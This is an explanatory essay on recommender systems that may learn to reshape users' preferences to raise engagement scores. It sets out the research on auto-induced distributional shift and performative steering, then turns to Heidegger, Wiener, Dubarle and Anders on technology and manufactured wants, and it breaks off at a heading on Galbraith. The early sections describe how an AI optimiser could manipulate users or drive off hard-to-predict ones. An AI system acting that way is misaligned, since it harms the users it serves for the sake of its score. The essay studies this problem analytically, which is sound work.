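# Optimisers that reshape human preferences to make them easier to satisfy

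## What it means for an optimiser to change what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees next, such as the videos on a home screen or the posts in a feed. Most large recommenders are optimisers, meaning that a training process repeatedly adjusts them to raise a numerical score, which usually counts something users do, such as clicking. A recommender can raise this score by finding out what people want and supplying it, or by changing what people want into something easier to supply. Machine learning researchers began to study the second possibility in earnest around 2020, mostly in simulations. Philosophers and economists worried about something like it well before recommenders existed.

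Suppose a video app shows each of its 1,000 users one recommended video a day. Half the users click 30% of the time and half click 10% of the time, so the app gets 200 clicks a day, a click rate of 20%. A month later the rate is 30%. At least three things could have caused the increase.

The app may have learned its users' tastes. In that case, the users who rarely clicked had always preferred gardening, but the app used to show them football and now shows them gardening.

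Or the users may be different people. The gardeners got bored and left, and 500 football fans, who click 30% of the time, took their place. (Had nobody taken their place, the app would get 150 clicks from 500 people. The rate would still be 30%, although the total had dropped, so it matters which of the two the score counts.)

Or the same 1,000 people are still there, but half of them have changed what they want. After a month of seeing football highlights, the gardeners have come to want them.

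The app's dashboard shows 300 clicks from 1,000 people in each of these cases. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out more generally that when a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways its objective rewards.

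*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the problem. A distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a learning system receives, and it is auto-induced if the system's own outputs cause it. The paper separates a change in who the users are, written P(x), such as gardeners leaving, from a change in what a given user chooses, written P(y|x), such as gardeners turning to football. Both also happen without the software causing them, as *Inherit4Rec* (2026) notes of industrial recommenders, whose user populations and interests change constantly. Krueger and colleagues add that the problem extends beyond feeds, because wherever training relies on human feedback, altering people's preferences is one way to get better feedback.

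Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the split into an equation. Write φ for the model that a platform runs today and θ for the model it is about to deploy. D(φ) and D(θ) are the populations of users, behaviour included, that result from running each model, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on population D. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

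This is a tautology, since the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same term, but it separates two sources of success. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The bracketed term is the change in that error caused by people responding to the new model, and reducing it is steering. Standard machine learning theory has no such term because it assumes that the population stays the same whatever the model predicts. A recommender violates this assumption when it predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) notes that the same distinction holds for scores other than accuracy.

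Steering is a wider idea than changing what people want. It also covers replacing the gardeners instead of converting them, and changing behaviour without changing tastes. If the app removes its search box, people will probably click on more recommended videos, even if nobody has come to like anything new. Economists often infer preferences from choices ("revealed" preferences) or ask people directly ("stated" preferences). Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that commercial recommenders rely mainly on choices, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Their own definition is broader and includes any mental process, conscious or not, that produces liking or disliking. The technical papers mostly use a narrower definition, in which a preference is a quantity that varies over time and governs which item a person picks. By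 that definition, a preference has changed if the same person, with the same options and information, would now pick differently. Behaviour and preference also influence each other. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often changes first and a new preference follows, so software that aims only at clicks may still change tastes.

### Reward, engagement and horizon

The reward is the score that training raises. In recommenders it is usually some form of engagement, which *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes as interactions such as watch time, views, likes and comments. Platforms can observe engagement but not satisfaction, and they can make money from engagement by selling advertising.

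X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to serve as an example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that when someone opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, scores them, removes stale and unsafe ones, and mixes the rest with advertisements. To score a post, a model predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting and blocking the author. The final score is the sum, over all the actions, of each probability times a weight, and unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights (X, 2026). *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the 2023 version a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so a 2% chance of a reply added as much to the score as a 54% chance of a like. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the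 reply to 5.0. Li and Gao distinguish the model's forecasts of users' reactions from the company's judgement about how much each reaction should count.

The forecasting is typically done by supervised learning, which adjusts a model until its predictions fit the outcomes of many past cases, such as whether a particular user clicked on a particular post. In reinforcement learning, a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes that in a recommender, these dynamics can include boredom and shifts in preference. Training favours actions that lead to high reward over time, which gives the user's future state a value.

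How much the future counts depends on the horizon, the number of future steps of reward that training takes into account. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each later reward:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0 only the present step counts, and the system is myopic.

Today, one gardener has a 30% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 10% chance of clicking on a football video, so showing football loses 0.2 expected clicks. To keep the sum short, suppose that one football video is enough to win this person over, and that from tomorrow they click on football 35% of the time. A myopic system shows gardening because it counts only today's loss of 0.2. A system with a longer horizon also counts the extra 0.05 clicks a day, which add up to 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ) and outweigh the loss once the discount factor γ is above 0.8. Both systems are rewarded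 for clicks, and nobody has instructed either one to change what gardeners want.

Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) described a growing trend towards optimising for long-term engagement, which companies have continued. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that Pinterest runs on its home feed, search and notifications. Its ideal objective is a discounted sum of whether the user keeps returning. Return visits are sparse and slow to arrive, so the deployed version uses signals that arrive sooner, such as saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, and gives less credit to those that come later. The motive is reasonable, since the researchers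 found that shallow, high-volume browsing is a misleading indicator of whether people return. The method works with supervised models as well as with reinforcement learning, so a supervised recommender isn't necessarily myopic, because its time horizon depends on the outcomes in its training data.

A company can also lengthen the horizon without changing the learning algorithm. If it runs two versions of a recommender for three months and keeps the one with more clicks, it favours whatever raised clicks over that period, including any change in the users. Hardt and colleagues count such A/B tests among the ways a firm can optimise over people's responses. In that case, the optimiser is the software together with the people who choose which version to keep.

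### Predictable users and users who are easy to satisfy

Writers on this subject switch between two descriptions of the users who raise an optimiser's score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes about more predictable users in his argument about click-through algorithms. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, refer to preferences that are easier to satisfy. Hardt and colleagues combine the two in the phrase "easier to predict and monetize". These properties are different, and a score can reward one without the other.

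A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks does better with a user who rarely clicks than with one who clicks half the time, while a system scored on clicks does far better with the second user. If a user clicks with probability p whatever the app shows, the best guess about the next video is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the expected reward per video is p. At p = 0.02, the guess is right 98% of the time and 100 videos bring in 2 clicks on average. At p = 0.5, the guess is right half the time and 100 videos bring in 50. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but has no value to a click-maximiser, and under X's formula, a user who reliably blocks the account behind every recommended post has negative value.

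The confusion is understandable, because predictability often helps. Imagine a person who each evening will watch a video on exactly one of ten topics, at random. An app with one slot to fill gets a click one evening in ten. If this person settles on a single topic, the app can get a click every evening, although the person has no greater appetite for videos than before. Real data blur the line further. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026)

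 finds that highly active users are also easier to predict, partly because long histories make stable tastes visible and partly because such users tend to have narrower interests.

Preferences can be easy to satisfy for reasons other than being easy to guess. Carroll and colleagues name two: more content may exist for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste can produce more engagement than a weak one. Their model shows the effect of strength. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list of numbers x, and the item's value to the user is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the first entry stands for gardening and the second for football, a user with a mild interest in both, u = (0.5, 0.5), gets a value of 0.5 from a football video, x = (0, 1). A football fan with u = (0, 2) gets 2 from the same video, and this difference doesn't depend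 on how well the system guesses either user's preferences.

Within the model, the fan really does get more out of the video, so an engagement score cannot show that anything went wrong when the all-rounder became a fan. Carroll and colleagues say that a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers score their systems in different ways. Krueger and colleagues score their recommender on how accurately it predicts users' behaviour. They point out that such a system can raise its score by driving away the people it predicts badly. A recommender scored on clicks would do better to keep an erratic user who clicks a lot.

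### An incentive, a learned behaviour and a changed person

The sentence "algorithms change what people want in order to get more clicks" packs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim that an optimiser changes what people want can mean three things. The first is that an incentive exists, meaning that changing users' preferences would raise the system's score. This can be shown on paper, given some assumption about how people respond to what they see. The second is that a system has learned to act on the incentive. Showing this requires training the system twice, once in a way that lets the payoff from changed users influence it and once in a way that does not, and looking for a difference in behaviour. The third is that real people have changed in the direction that the score rewards. Showing this requires measuring users' preferences and comparing them with those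 of people who did not use the system, since tastes drift anyway.

None of these claims implies the next. An incentive can exist without any system acting on it, for reasons that come mostly from Krueger and colleagues. A myopic algorithm may never account for the effect of its outputs on its users, in which case the incentive stays hidden. Even when the incentive isn't hidden, learning which recommendations would change people may be too hard, or something else, such as better prediction, may improve performance more.

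An experiment in which a system learns to change simulated users' preferences does not show that any real person's preferences have changed. In Krueger and colleagues' toy news environment, seeing an article at the top of the list always raises a simulated reader's interest in its topic, because the researchers wrote that rule. Real readers' interests may be harder to change, or they may tire of the topic.

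People's preferences can also change under a recommender that has no incentive to change them, and Carroll and colleagues warn that even myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. If a survey found that the app's users had grown fonder of football, that would not show that the app had learned to make them fonder of it. Some changes are welcome, or come from good arguments and evidence, so Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove a system's incentive to alter preferences than give it an incentive to preserve them.

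Evidence about deployed systems is hard to get. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice. Outsiders also struggle to find out what these systems have learned. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's released code backwards from the feed and found 13 points where running code depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The ranking components were among the least open to inspection. Readers can see from the public formula what kinds of behaviour X rewards, but not how the trained model behaves.

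In the 1950s the German philosopher Martin Heidegger claimed that modern technology makes everything, including people, appear as "standing reserve", meaning stock available to be ordered and used. Did he predict what the technical work later found, or do only readers who already know that work see a resemblance?

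## Heidegger's claim that technology orders people as standing reserve

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), a study of what it means for something to be. He joined the Nazi Party in May 1933 and remained a member until the regime fell, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* records. After the war, the French military government barred him from teaching. On 1 December 1949 he gave four lectures to a club of businessmen in Bremen, his first in public since the war. He expanded the second into *The Question Concerning Technology*, which he delivered in Munich in 1953 and published in 1954. His best-known remarks about technology come from that essay.

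### Why "a means to an end" is not enough

Heidegger agrees with the view, which everyone accepts, that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine is far more complicated than a sawmill in the Black Forest, but people built both for a purpose. He argues, however, that this view misses what is distinctive about modern technology and makes mastering it look like the only possible response. If technology is a tool, people only have to use it properly and stay in charge of it, and they will try harder to master it "the more technology threatens to slip from human control".

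Heidegger describes this as a difference between the correct and the true. A correct statement gets something right about a thing, while a true one shows what the thing is. Describing a wedding as a procedure that changes two people's tax status would be correct, but someone who knew only that would not know what a wedding is.

To get from the correct statement to the true one, Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted four causes, which Heidegger illustrates with a silver chalice: the silver, the shape, the religious rite the chalice is for, and the silversmith. People today tend to think of the silversmith as the only real cause, because he produces the effect. Heidegger claims that the Greeks saw all four as jointly responsible for the chalice, and that the silversmith's part was to consider the other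 three and bring them together. All four let something appear that was not there before. He calls this "bringing-forth", and counts a blossom opening as another example. Bringing-forth is a form of what he calls revealing, in which something shows up for people as what it is. He concludes that technology, as a means, is a way of revealing.

The history in this argument is doubtful. Heidegger writes that Aristotle did not recognise a cause that produces an effect, but Aristotle's *Physics* lists the source of a change among the four causes and gives the example of a father and his child. The mistake does not undermine the rest of the essay, which depends only on the weaker point that people who make and use things have some understanding of what those things are, and that this understanding can differ from one age to another.

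### The power plant on the Rhine

Heidegger argues that old and modern technology reveal the world differently. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. A peasant sows grain, leaves it to grow and watches over it. By contrast, a mining company treats land as a coal deposit, and a mechanised farm treats soil in much the same way. Heidegger calls the modern way of revealing a "challenging", or challenging-forth, which "puts to nature the unreasonable demand that it supply energy". People extract things in this way to feed some further process, and they aim at "the maximum yield at the minimum expense".

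The line between old and new technology is less sharp than these examples suggest. Medieval millers also stored energy on a small scale, by damming streams to form ponds so that they could grind when they chose. Heidegger is probably describing a difference of degree, and his case gets stronger as the processes become more connected.

The Rhine is Heidegger's main example of linked processes. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. The power plant uses the river's water pressure to turn turbines, which drive generators that send current through a network of cables. Heidegger writes that "the river is dammed up into the power plant", rather than that the plant is built into the river, because what the river now is, a supplier of water power, depends on what the plant needs. He considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape,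 and answers that perhaps it is, but only as something the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups to inspect.

Heidegger calls things that show up in this way *Bestand*, an ordinary German word for stock, which his translator William Lovitt renders as "standing-reserve". He writes that "everywhere everything is ordered to stand by, to be immediately at hand", so that it can be ordered again. An airliner on a runway stands there as available transport, though it looks like an object, and every part of it has to be ready for take-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead translates *Bestand* as "stock", as in a warehouse, because one piece of stock can replace another. In a late seminar, recorded in *Four Seminars*, Heidegger went further and held that, strictly speaking, there are no objects any more, only "consumer goods", and that the consumer also has a place in the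 market.

In *Positionality*, the Bremen lecture he later expanded, Heidegger asks where such chains of ordering end. He follows coal through one of them (*Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, trans. Andrew Mitchell, 2012). Coal gives heat, heat makes steam, steam drives turbines, the turbines keep a factory running, and the factory's machines make tools that people use to run and maintain more machines. He answers that the chain "runs out to nothing" and only "enters into its circuit", so no final product would complete it.

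Heidegger calls the way of seeing in which everything appears as standing reserve *Gestell*, or enframing. In everyday German a *Gestell* is a rack or frame, and he admits that his use of the word is strange. He takes the prefix *Ge-* to mean a gathering, as in *Gebirg*, a mountain range, which gathers single mountains into one thing. Enframing likewise gathers all the separate acts of ordering. He insists that it is itself "nothing technological", so it is not a part of any machine. Translators have not settled on an English word. Mitchell uses "positionality", and Babich, in *Constellating Technology*, suggests "The Set-Up".

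### The forester and the newspaper reader

Heidegger asks who orders nature as standing reserve and answers, "Obviously, man". He adds that people can do this only because something has already challenged them to exploit nature. He then asks whether people don't belong in the standing reserve even more originally than nature does, and gives a forester as an example.

The forester measures felled timber and seems to walk the same path through the wood as his grandfather did. But he is now "commanded by profit-making in the lumber industry, whether he knows it or not". The industry has to supply cellulose to meet the need for paper, which goes to newspapers and illustrated magazines. These get the public to swallow whatever they print, so that "a set configuration of opinion becomes available on demand".

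Labour and materials link the forester to the lumber industry and the demand for paper. He makes the same movements as his grandfather, but the paper trade now helps determine which trees are felled and when. This doesn't require any change in what he wants. He may love the wood exactly as his grandfather did, and the industry will still get its cellulose as long as he measures the timber.

Only the link between the press and its readers concerns what people think. The readers' opinion, rather than their labour, is the stock that someone can call on when needed. This is the closest the essay comes to describing a system that reshapes people to suit its own purposes, but it differs from such a system in two ways. An opinion is not the same as a preference, since a reader may adopt a newspaper's view of a treaty without coming to want anything new. Heidegger also doesn't write that readers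 whose opinions have been shaped go on to buy more newspapers, which is how the press would profit from having changed them.

Heidegger also does not say who demands the opinion. Babich offers a partial answer based on the setting of the 1949 lectures. West Germany had just been founded, its political direction was still in question, and newspapers and radio were ways of organising a public so that political planning could go ahead. On this reading, whoever needs public consent demands the opinion.

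In Bremen Heidegger also discussed radio, and went further than in the published essay. In a passage Babich quotes, he calls the listener who turns the dial "locked in as a piece of the standing reserve", even if the listener feels free to switch the set off. He then imagines every radio receiver on earth suddenly disappearing, and asks who could grasp "the cluelessness, the boredom, the emptiness" that would follow.

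This claim about dependence is closer to the subject of wants than the forester passage is. It leaves open whether radio created the emptiness, and so manufactured a demand for broadcasts, or met an existing demand by covering up an emptiness that was already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes profound boredom as the mood that Heidegger attributes to the whole technological age, in which things matter to people only as temporary diversions. That suggests the emptiness was already there, although radio could easily have both relieved it and deepened it. Günther Anders and Herbert Marcuse, who had both studied with Heidegger, later wrote about manufactured needs much more directly.

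Just before the forester, Heidegger cites two phrases as evidence that people belong in the standing reserve: "human resources" and "the supply of patients for a clinic". The first describes workers as an input. The second describes patients as something a clinic needs in steady supply, as a factory needs coal, although one would expect the clinic to exist for the sake of its patients. Both phrases concern how administrators count people. Neither implies that anyone has altered what a worker or a patient wants, and Heidegger does not suggest that clinics make people ill to maintain the supply.

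Heidegger also gives an example from labour in the Bremen text. He says that men and women have to report for a work service, where one person positions another and demands information and an accounting from him. *Gestellung*, the German word for reporting to be conscripted, shares a root with *Gestell*. Babich notes that the authorities did not think Heidegger important enough to keep at the university and conscripted him into the Volkssturm, the militia that the Nazis raised late in the war.

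### Why people are never mere standing reserve

In the sentence after the forester example, Heidegger adds a qualification that changes the claim, though summaries of the essay often omit it. Because people are challenged "more originally than are the energies of nature", a person "never is transformed into mere standing-reserve". His reason is that man "takes part in ordering as a way of revealing". Unlike coal, the forester takes part in ordering because he measures and records the timber, which someone has to do before it can be treated as stock.

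Several pages later Heidegger seems to say the opposite. He describes a situation in which things no longer concern people even as objects, and man is "nothing but the orderer of the standing-reserve". He warns that man too will soon "have to be taken as standing-reserve".

The passages are compatible because they use different verbs. Heidegger denies that people can be *transformed into* mere standing reserve, but he warns that they may be *taken as* standing reserve. The denial is about what people are, and the warning is about how they appear to others and to themselves. A hospital manager who plans for next year's supply of patients takes them as stock, but they remain people who can refuse treatment or complain about the plan. The manager may also be taken as stock by whoever draws up the staffing budget.

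In Heidegger's account, people are not mere standing reserve because they do the ordering. This role also endangers them, because a person who does nothing except order stock eventually can think of everything, including himself, only as stock. Heidegger adds that this person will feel powerful. Just when the threat is greatest, man "exalts himself to the posture of lord of the earth" and has the impression that everything he meets is his own construction.

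The radio listener of 1949 is harder to reconcile with Heidegger's 1953 claim that people are never "mere" standing reserve, since Heidegger calls him a piece of the standing reserve outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes *Bestand* as the basic character of entities "including us humans", without that qualification. Heidegger may have softened his view between 1949 and 1953. More likely, "mere" means that people can belong to the standing reserve, as labour or as an audience, without that being all they are.

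Heidegger argues that if people came to be taken as stock, they could no longer see a river or a person as anything except something to use, because enframing "drives out every other possibility of revealing". He is not claiming that they would have the wrong desires. Nor does he think the threat comes mainly from deadly machines, writing that "What is dangerous is not technology". His interpreters explain this loss differently, and two of the readings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes have opposing implications for human wants.

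Hubert Dreyfus describes modern technology as a drive towards flexibility and efficiency for their own sake. It pushes practices that resist efficient ordering to the margins or alters them until they fit, as when friendship turns into networking. On this reading, people's habits change, and probably their wants too, because some ways of living are easier to organise than others.

Mark Wrathall reads Heidegger in almost the opposite way. On his reading, technology arranges the world to serve whatever aims people happen to have, and turns everything into an option they can pick and later exchange. As a result, nothing matters more than a passing whim. For this reason, Wrathall's Heidegger would object even to a recommender that learned its users' tastes perfectly and left those tastes unchanged, though such a system would pass most of the tests that engineers have proposed for preference manipulation.

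### A claim without an agent, a quantity or a test

In claiming that people appear as standing reserve, Heidegger accuses nobody. He writes that modern technology is "no merely human doing". In the Bremen version, he grants that the ordering of nature unavoidably looks like a human scheme of exploitation, but he calls this appearance "a mere illusion". He says that ordering, considered in its essence, is directed not to "spoils and profit" but "always to the orderable", meaning that it makes things available for further ordering.

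This fits poorly with Heidegger's example of the forester, who he says is commanded by profit-making in the lumber industry. Heidegger could reply that profit is an effect of ordering, and that he is describing what lies behind such effects. Either way, replacing the owner of the lumber company or the editor of the newspaper would not change the situation he describes. His account has no place for a press baron with a plan or a training process that selects whatever raises a score.

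The essay contains no measured quantity either. An engineer could specify "maximum yield at the minimum expense" for a power plant, but Heidegger doesn't say what the yield is for public opinion or how anyone would know that it had risen. A recommender's reward, by contrast, is a number that its designers have to choose before training begins.

It is also hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim. If a forester protested that he works for love of the wood, Heidegger could reply that the claim holds "whether he knows it or not". If someone points to the river as part of a landscape, Heidegger counts the landscape as stock for the holiday industry. The dates present a bigger difficulty. Heidegger holds that enframing is already at work in modern physics, which treats nature as a set of forces that one can calculate in advance. But by his own account, this kind of physics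 began in the seventeenth century and machine technology only in the second half of the eighteenth, so it is hard to see how technology could have shaped the physics. He accepts the dates but dismisses the objection, writing that "thought historically, it does not hit upon the truth".

Such a claim can still be useful because it may draw attention to something common and easily overlooked, such as how hospital staff talk about patients, and readers can judge whether it fits the cases they know. It is an account of how a society might come to regard opinion as something to be produced and kept available. This is separate from, and prior to, the claims that an incentive exists, that a system has learned to act on it, or that real people have changed. The exception is the end of the forester passage, where Heidegger makes an ordinary causal claim that newspapers and magazines fix what the public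 thinks. One could test this by comparing similar people who do and don't read them, but Heidegger cites no such comparison.

In the most notorious sentence of the Bremen lectures, Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture is "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers and death camps, the blockading and starving of countries, and the production of hydrogen bombs. In the published essay he kept the remark that agriculture is now a mechanised food industry but left out the comparison. A description general enough to make a combine harvester and a gas chamber the same leaves out who did what to whom. The comparison is worse coming from a man who had belonged to the party that built the camps. The same loss of detail would matter in less terrible cases. Saying that a newspaper orders its readers as standing reserve doesn't help anyone judge whether it informs or manipulates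 them, because on Heidegger's account it would do so either way.

In a related criticism reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that Heidegger treats technology as having one essence that causes most of the problems of modern civilisation, and so loses touch with actual technical systems. With Dana Belu, he adds that such a sweeping view leads to fatalism. Heidegger's defenders reply that people cannot simply decide to see the world differently, but can change their everyday practices, which may open up new possibilities. This reply has support in the essay, where Heidegger denies that enframing is "a fate that compels". Feenberg's complaint about detail seems harder to answer, because nothing in the essay would help a firm choose between two ranking rules.

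### *The Turning* and the remark about cybernetics

*The Turning*, the last of Heidegger's four Bremen lectures, published in 1962, considers what people can do about technology. Heidegger rules out the most natural proposal, which is to take control. He says technology will never let itself be mastered "by a human doing founded merely on itself". But enframing is one of the ways in which things have shown up for people in the course of history, and such ways change. It can give way to another only with human cooperation, by which he means thinking about what technology is before asking what to do about it. He compares the process to getting over grief, which people go through but cannot complete by an act of will.

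He also denies that anyone can foresee the change. A new way of revealing cannot be "logically and historiographically predicted", and "no one knows" when or how it will come. He then criticises forecasting itself. In his view, people who try to calculate a picture of the future are still thinking technologically, and so are those who describe the present "in terms of decline and loss". They list symptoms, and because they can always find more, the list itself becomes a standing reserve. This passage is a difficulty for anyone who reads Heidegger as making a prediction.

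Heidegger broke the rule himself. On the same page he tells his audience that their hearing and seeing "are perishing through radio and film", which is a symptom of decline. He is also claiming that media change the people who use them, though he is describing a change in their ability to perceive, not in their tastes.

In September 1966 Heidegger gave an interview to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, which published it in 1976, days after his death. When the interviewers asked what was taking the place of philosophy, he answered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts what it does next, as a thermostat does. Heidegger also said in the interview that photographs of the Earth taken from the Moon had frightened him. Caygill, a philosopher who has studied the interview,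 concludes that the pictures only confirmed what Heidegger already believed, including that cybernetics had taken philosophy's place.

Heidegger's 1954 essay supports Caygill on this point. Heidegger writes that physics will never give up the demand that nature be "orderable as a system of information", and that causality seems to be shrinking into "a reporting" of standing reserves that somebody has to secure. In that picture, nature now supplies data about itself as well as energy, so that people can order it more reliably.

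The forester's chain lacks this kind of reporting. Timber becomes paper and paper is used to shape opinion, but the passage describes no information returning from readers to the newspaper, so the newspaper cannot learn which articles readers accept most easily. Cybernetics studies this kind of feedback. Heidegger named the field in the interview but did not describe how a machine might use feedback from people, or what it might do to them in the process.

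## Wiener, Anders, Galbraith and Marcuse on manufactured wants

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave cybernetics its name and published *Cybernetics*, his book on machines and feedback, in 1948. On 28 December of that year, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

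### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle's machine would collect information, for instance on production and markets, and work out from average human psychology how a situation would probably develop. A state could then choose its best move. Dubarle relied on John von Neumann's theory of games, which treats people as players who each pick a strategy based on what the others may do. The state would be the best-informed player in every game. It could, without violence, leave any other player to choose between ruin and planned co-operation.

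The word *mesures* is ambiguous in Dubarle's French text, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints. His machine takes into account the *mesures* that can be taken at a given moment. Wiener's English version translates these as quantities that one can measure, but *prendre des mesures* more often means taking steps. The machine only forecasts if Dubarle meant measurements, but if he meant steps, it forecasts how people will respond to each step the state might take, which is close to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

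Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, mainly because forecasts about people are unstable. He compared human affairs to a game with incomplete, changing rules, which change partly because the players react to each result. His example was the American presidential election of the month before, when Gallup had predicted that Thomas Dewey would win, but voters chose Harry Truman. He thought such forecasts could become stable only if either most players were so unaware of the game that skilled players could exploit them, perhaps after finding a way to paralyse public awareness, or people willingly left the decisions to a few privileged leaders.

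In Dubarle's account, rulers shape people by keeping them ignorant or relying on their deference, and so gain forecasts that hold. He had therefore described a motive for changing people, which was to predict them better. But he meant changes to their awareness and obedience, and did not suggest that rulers would alter what people like.

Wiener thought the machine was too crude to take control of anyone by itself. He worried that a group of people would use it to increase their power over everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had designed them. He argued that people were protected from the machine because it could not account for how widely human behaviour varies. It could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, where chance hardly matters and "the statistical differences among individuals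 are nil". In physics, entropy measures disorder, and a closed system in which it keeps rising ends up uniform.

A little arithmetic shows why sameness would help a machine that reasons from averages. Suppose it forecasts how many hours of television each of n people will watch tonight. Write xᵢ for the true figure for person i and m for the average. If the machine forecasts m for everybody, its average squared error is

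(1/n) × [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²]

which is the variance, the standard measure of how much people differ. If half the population watches nothing and half watches four hours, the machine forecasts two hours and is wrong about every person by two hours, so the average squared error is 4. If everyone watches two hours, the average is unchanged and the error is zero.

This protection disappears once the machine keeps a record of each person. It can then forecast no hours for the abstainers and four for the others, and be right about everyone without making them more alike. Variation within a person is still an obstacle, as when someone watches four hours one night and none the next. Wiener allowed for this too, since he also required chance to be negligible. But he was relying partly on differences between individuals, and a personalised recommender makes use of those differences.

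Wiener treated uniformity as something the machine would need, but didn't ask whether the machine might cause it. Yet the same chapter discusses machines that learn. He separates constraints, which the designer fixes, from preferences, which are statistical leanings that allow other behaviour. A chess machine that learns may turn without notice into a machine that does something else, unless its designer builds in the rules of chess as constraints. He also compares a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He likens a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made. He did not connect these warnings with Dubarle's machine, so he never considered one that learns for itself that it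 does better when people change.

### Anders on broadcasting

In his main work on radio and television, published in 1956, Günther Anders argues that broadcasting shapes listeners to fit the goods that industry supplies.

Part of the argument comes from Heidegger. In *The Obsolescence of Man*, Anders begins by rejecting the view that radio and television are only means, whose effects depend entirely on how people use them. Someone who turns on the television to take part in a religious service gets only a picture of one, whatever their intentions. Heidegger had made the same objection to calling technology a means to an end, and Anders applied it to broadcasting. In *The World as Phantom and as Matrix*, a shortened English version of the argument, Anders (1956) adds that people who receive the world through a screen are no longer "in the world". This recalls "being-in-the-world", Heidegger's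 term for human existence in *Being and Time*. Anders also writes that the world is now "stored up" like a commodity for future use. This resembles Heidegger's idea of standing reserve, although Anders could have arrived at it independently.

Anders adds an economic motive. A manufacturer, he points out, wants as many separate customers as possible, each buying a copy to meet the same need, rather than a crowd that shares one product. Cinemas don't achieve this because hundreds of people watch a single screen. Television comes closer, since every household receives the programme separately and has to buy a set. Anders calls the viewer a homeworker who makes himself into a "mass man" by consuming mass products in his leisure time, and who pays for the equipment instead of earning a wage.

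Factories that turn out identical goods need identical demand, so Anders counts the standardising of needs among the tasks of production. He thinks this happens mostly through the goods themselves, as people get used to what they own and come to need it. He claims, for example, that the real function of Coca-Cola is to produce a thirst for more Coca-Cola. One purchase also leads to others, as when the owner of a car has to buy petrol. People who still don't want what is on offer come under moral pressure, which Anders sums up in the rule "Learn to need what is offered to you", and those who don't buy look like nonconformists.

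Anders had once broken this rule himself. In 1941 a policeman stopped him as he walked along a highway outside Los Angeles and asked what was wrong with his car. Anders said he had never owned a car because he had never needed one, and that he needed books more. The policeman took him for an intellectual playing the fool, and Anders escaped further questions only because a friend drove up in an imposing six-seater.

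In Anders's account, manufacturers and broadcasters shape people through products, habit and the fear of standing out, and they gain repeat sales. Heidegger's forester passage describes only the shaping of opinion, whereas Anders explains how shaping people is profitable, because a product creates a need that ensures more of it will be made.

Anders's evidence is thin, consisting largely of anecdotes and striking phrases. He admits that his comparison between offers and moral duties is a philosophical exaggeration, though one "in the direction of truth". His claim is also hard to test. He writes that people and the world they receive now fit each other like hand and glove, and that the mould always meets someone whom earlier moulds have already shaped. If every consumer has already been shaped, nobody can compare people's wants before and after the shaping. A researcher could still have compared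 similar families with and without a television, but Anders, like Heidegger, cites no such study.

The motive he describes also applies less widely than he suggests. A factory with one product needs everyone to want the same thing, but a seller with a million items can profit from as many different wants, as long as each is cheap to satisfy.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's reply

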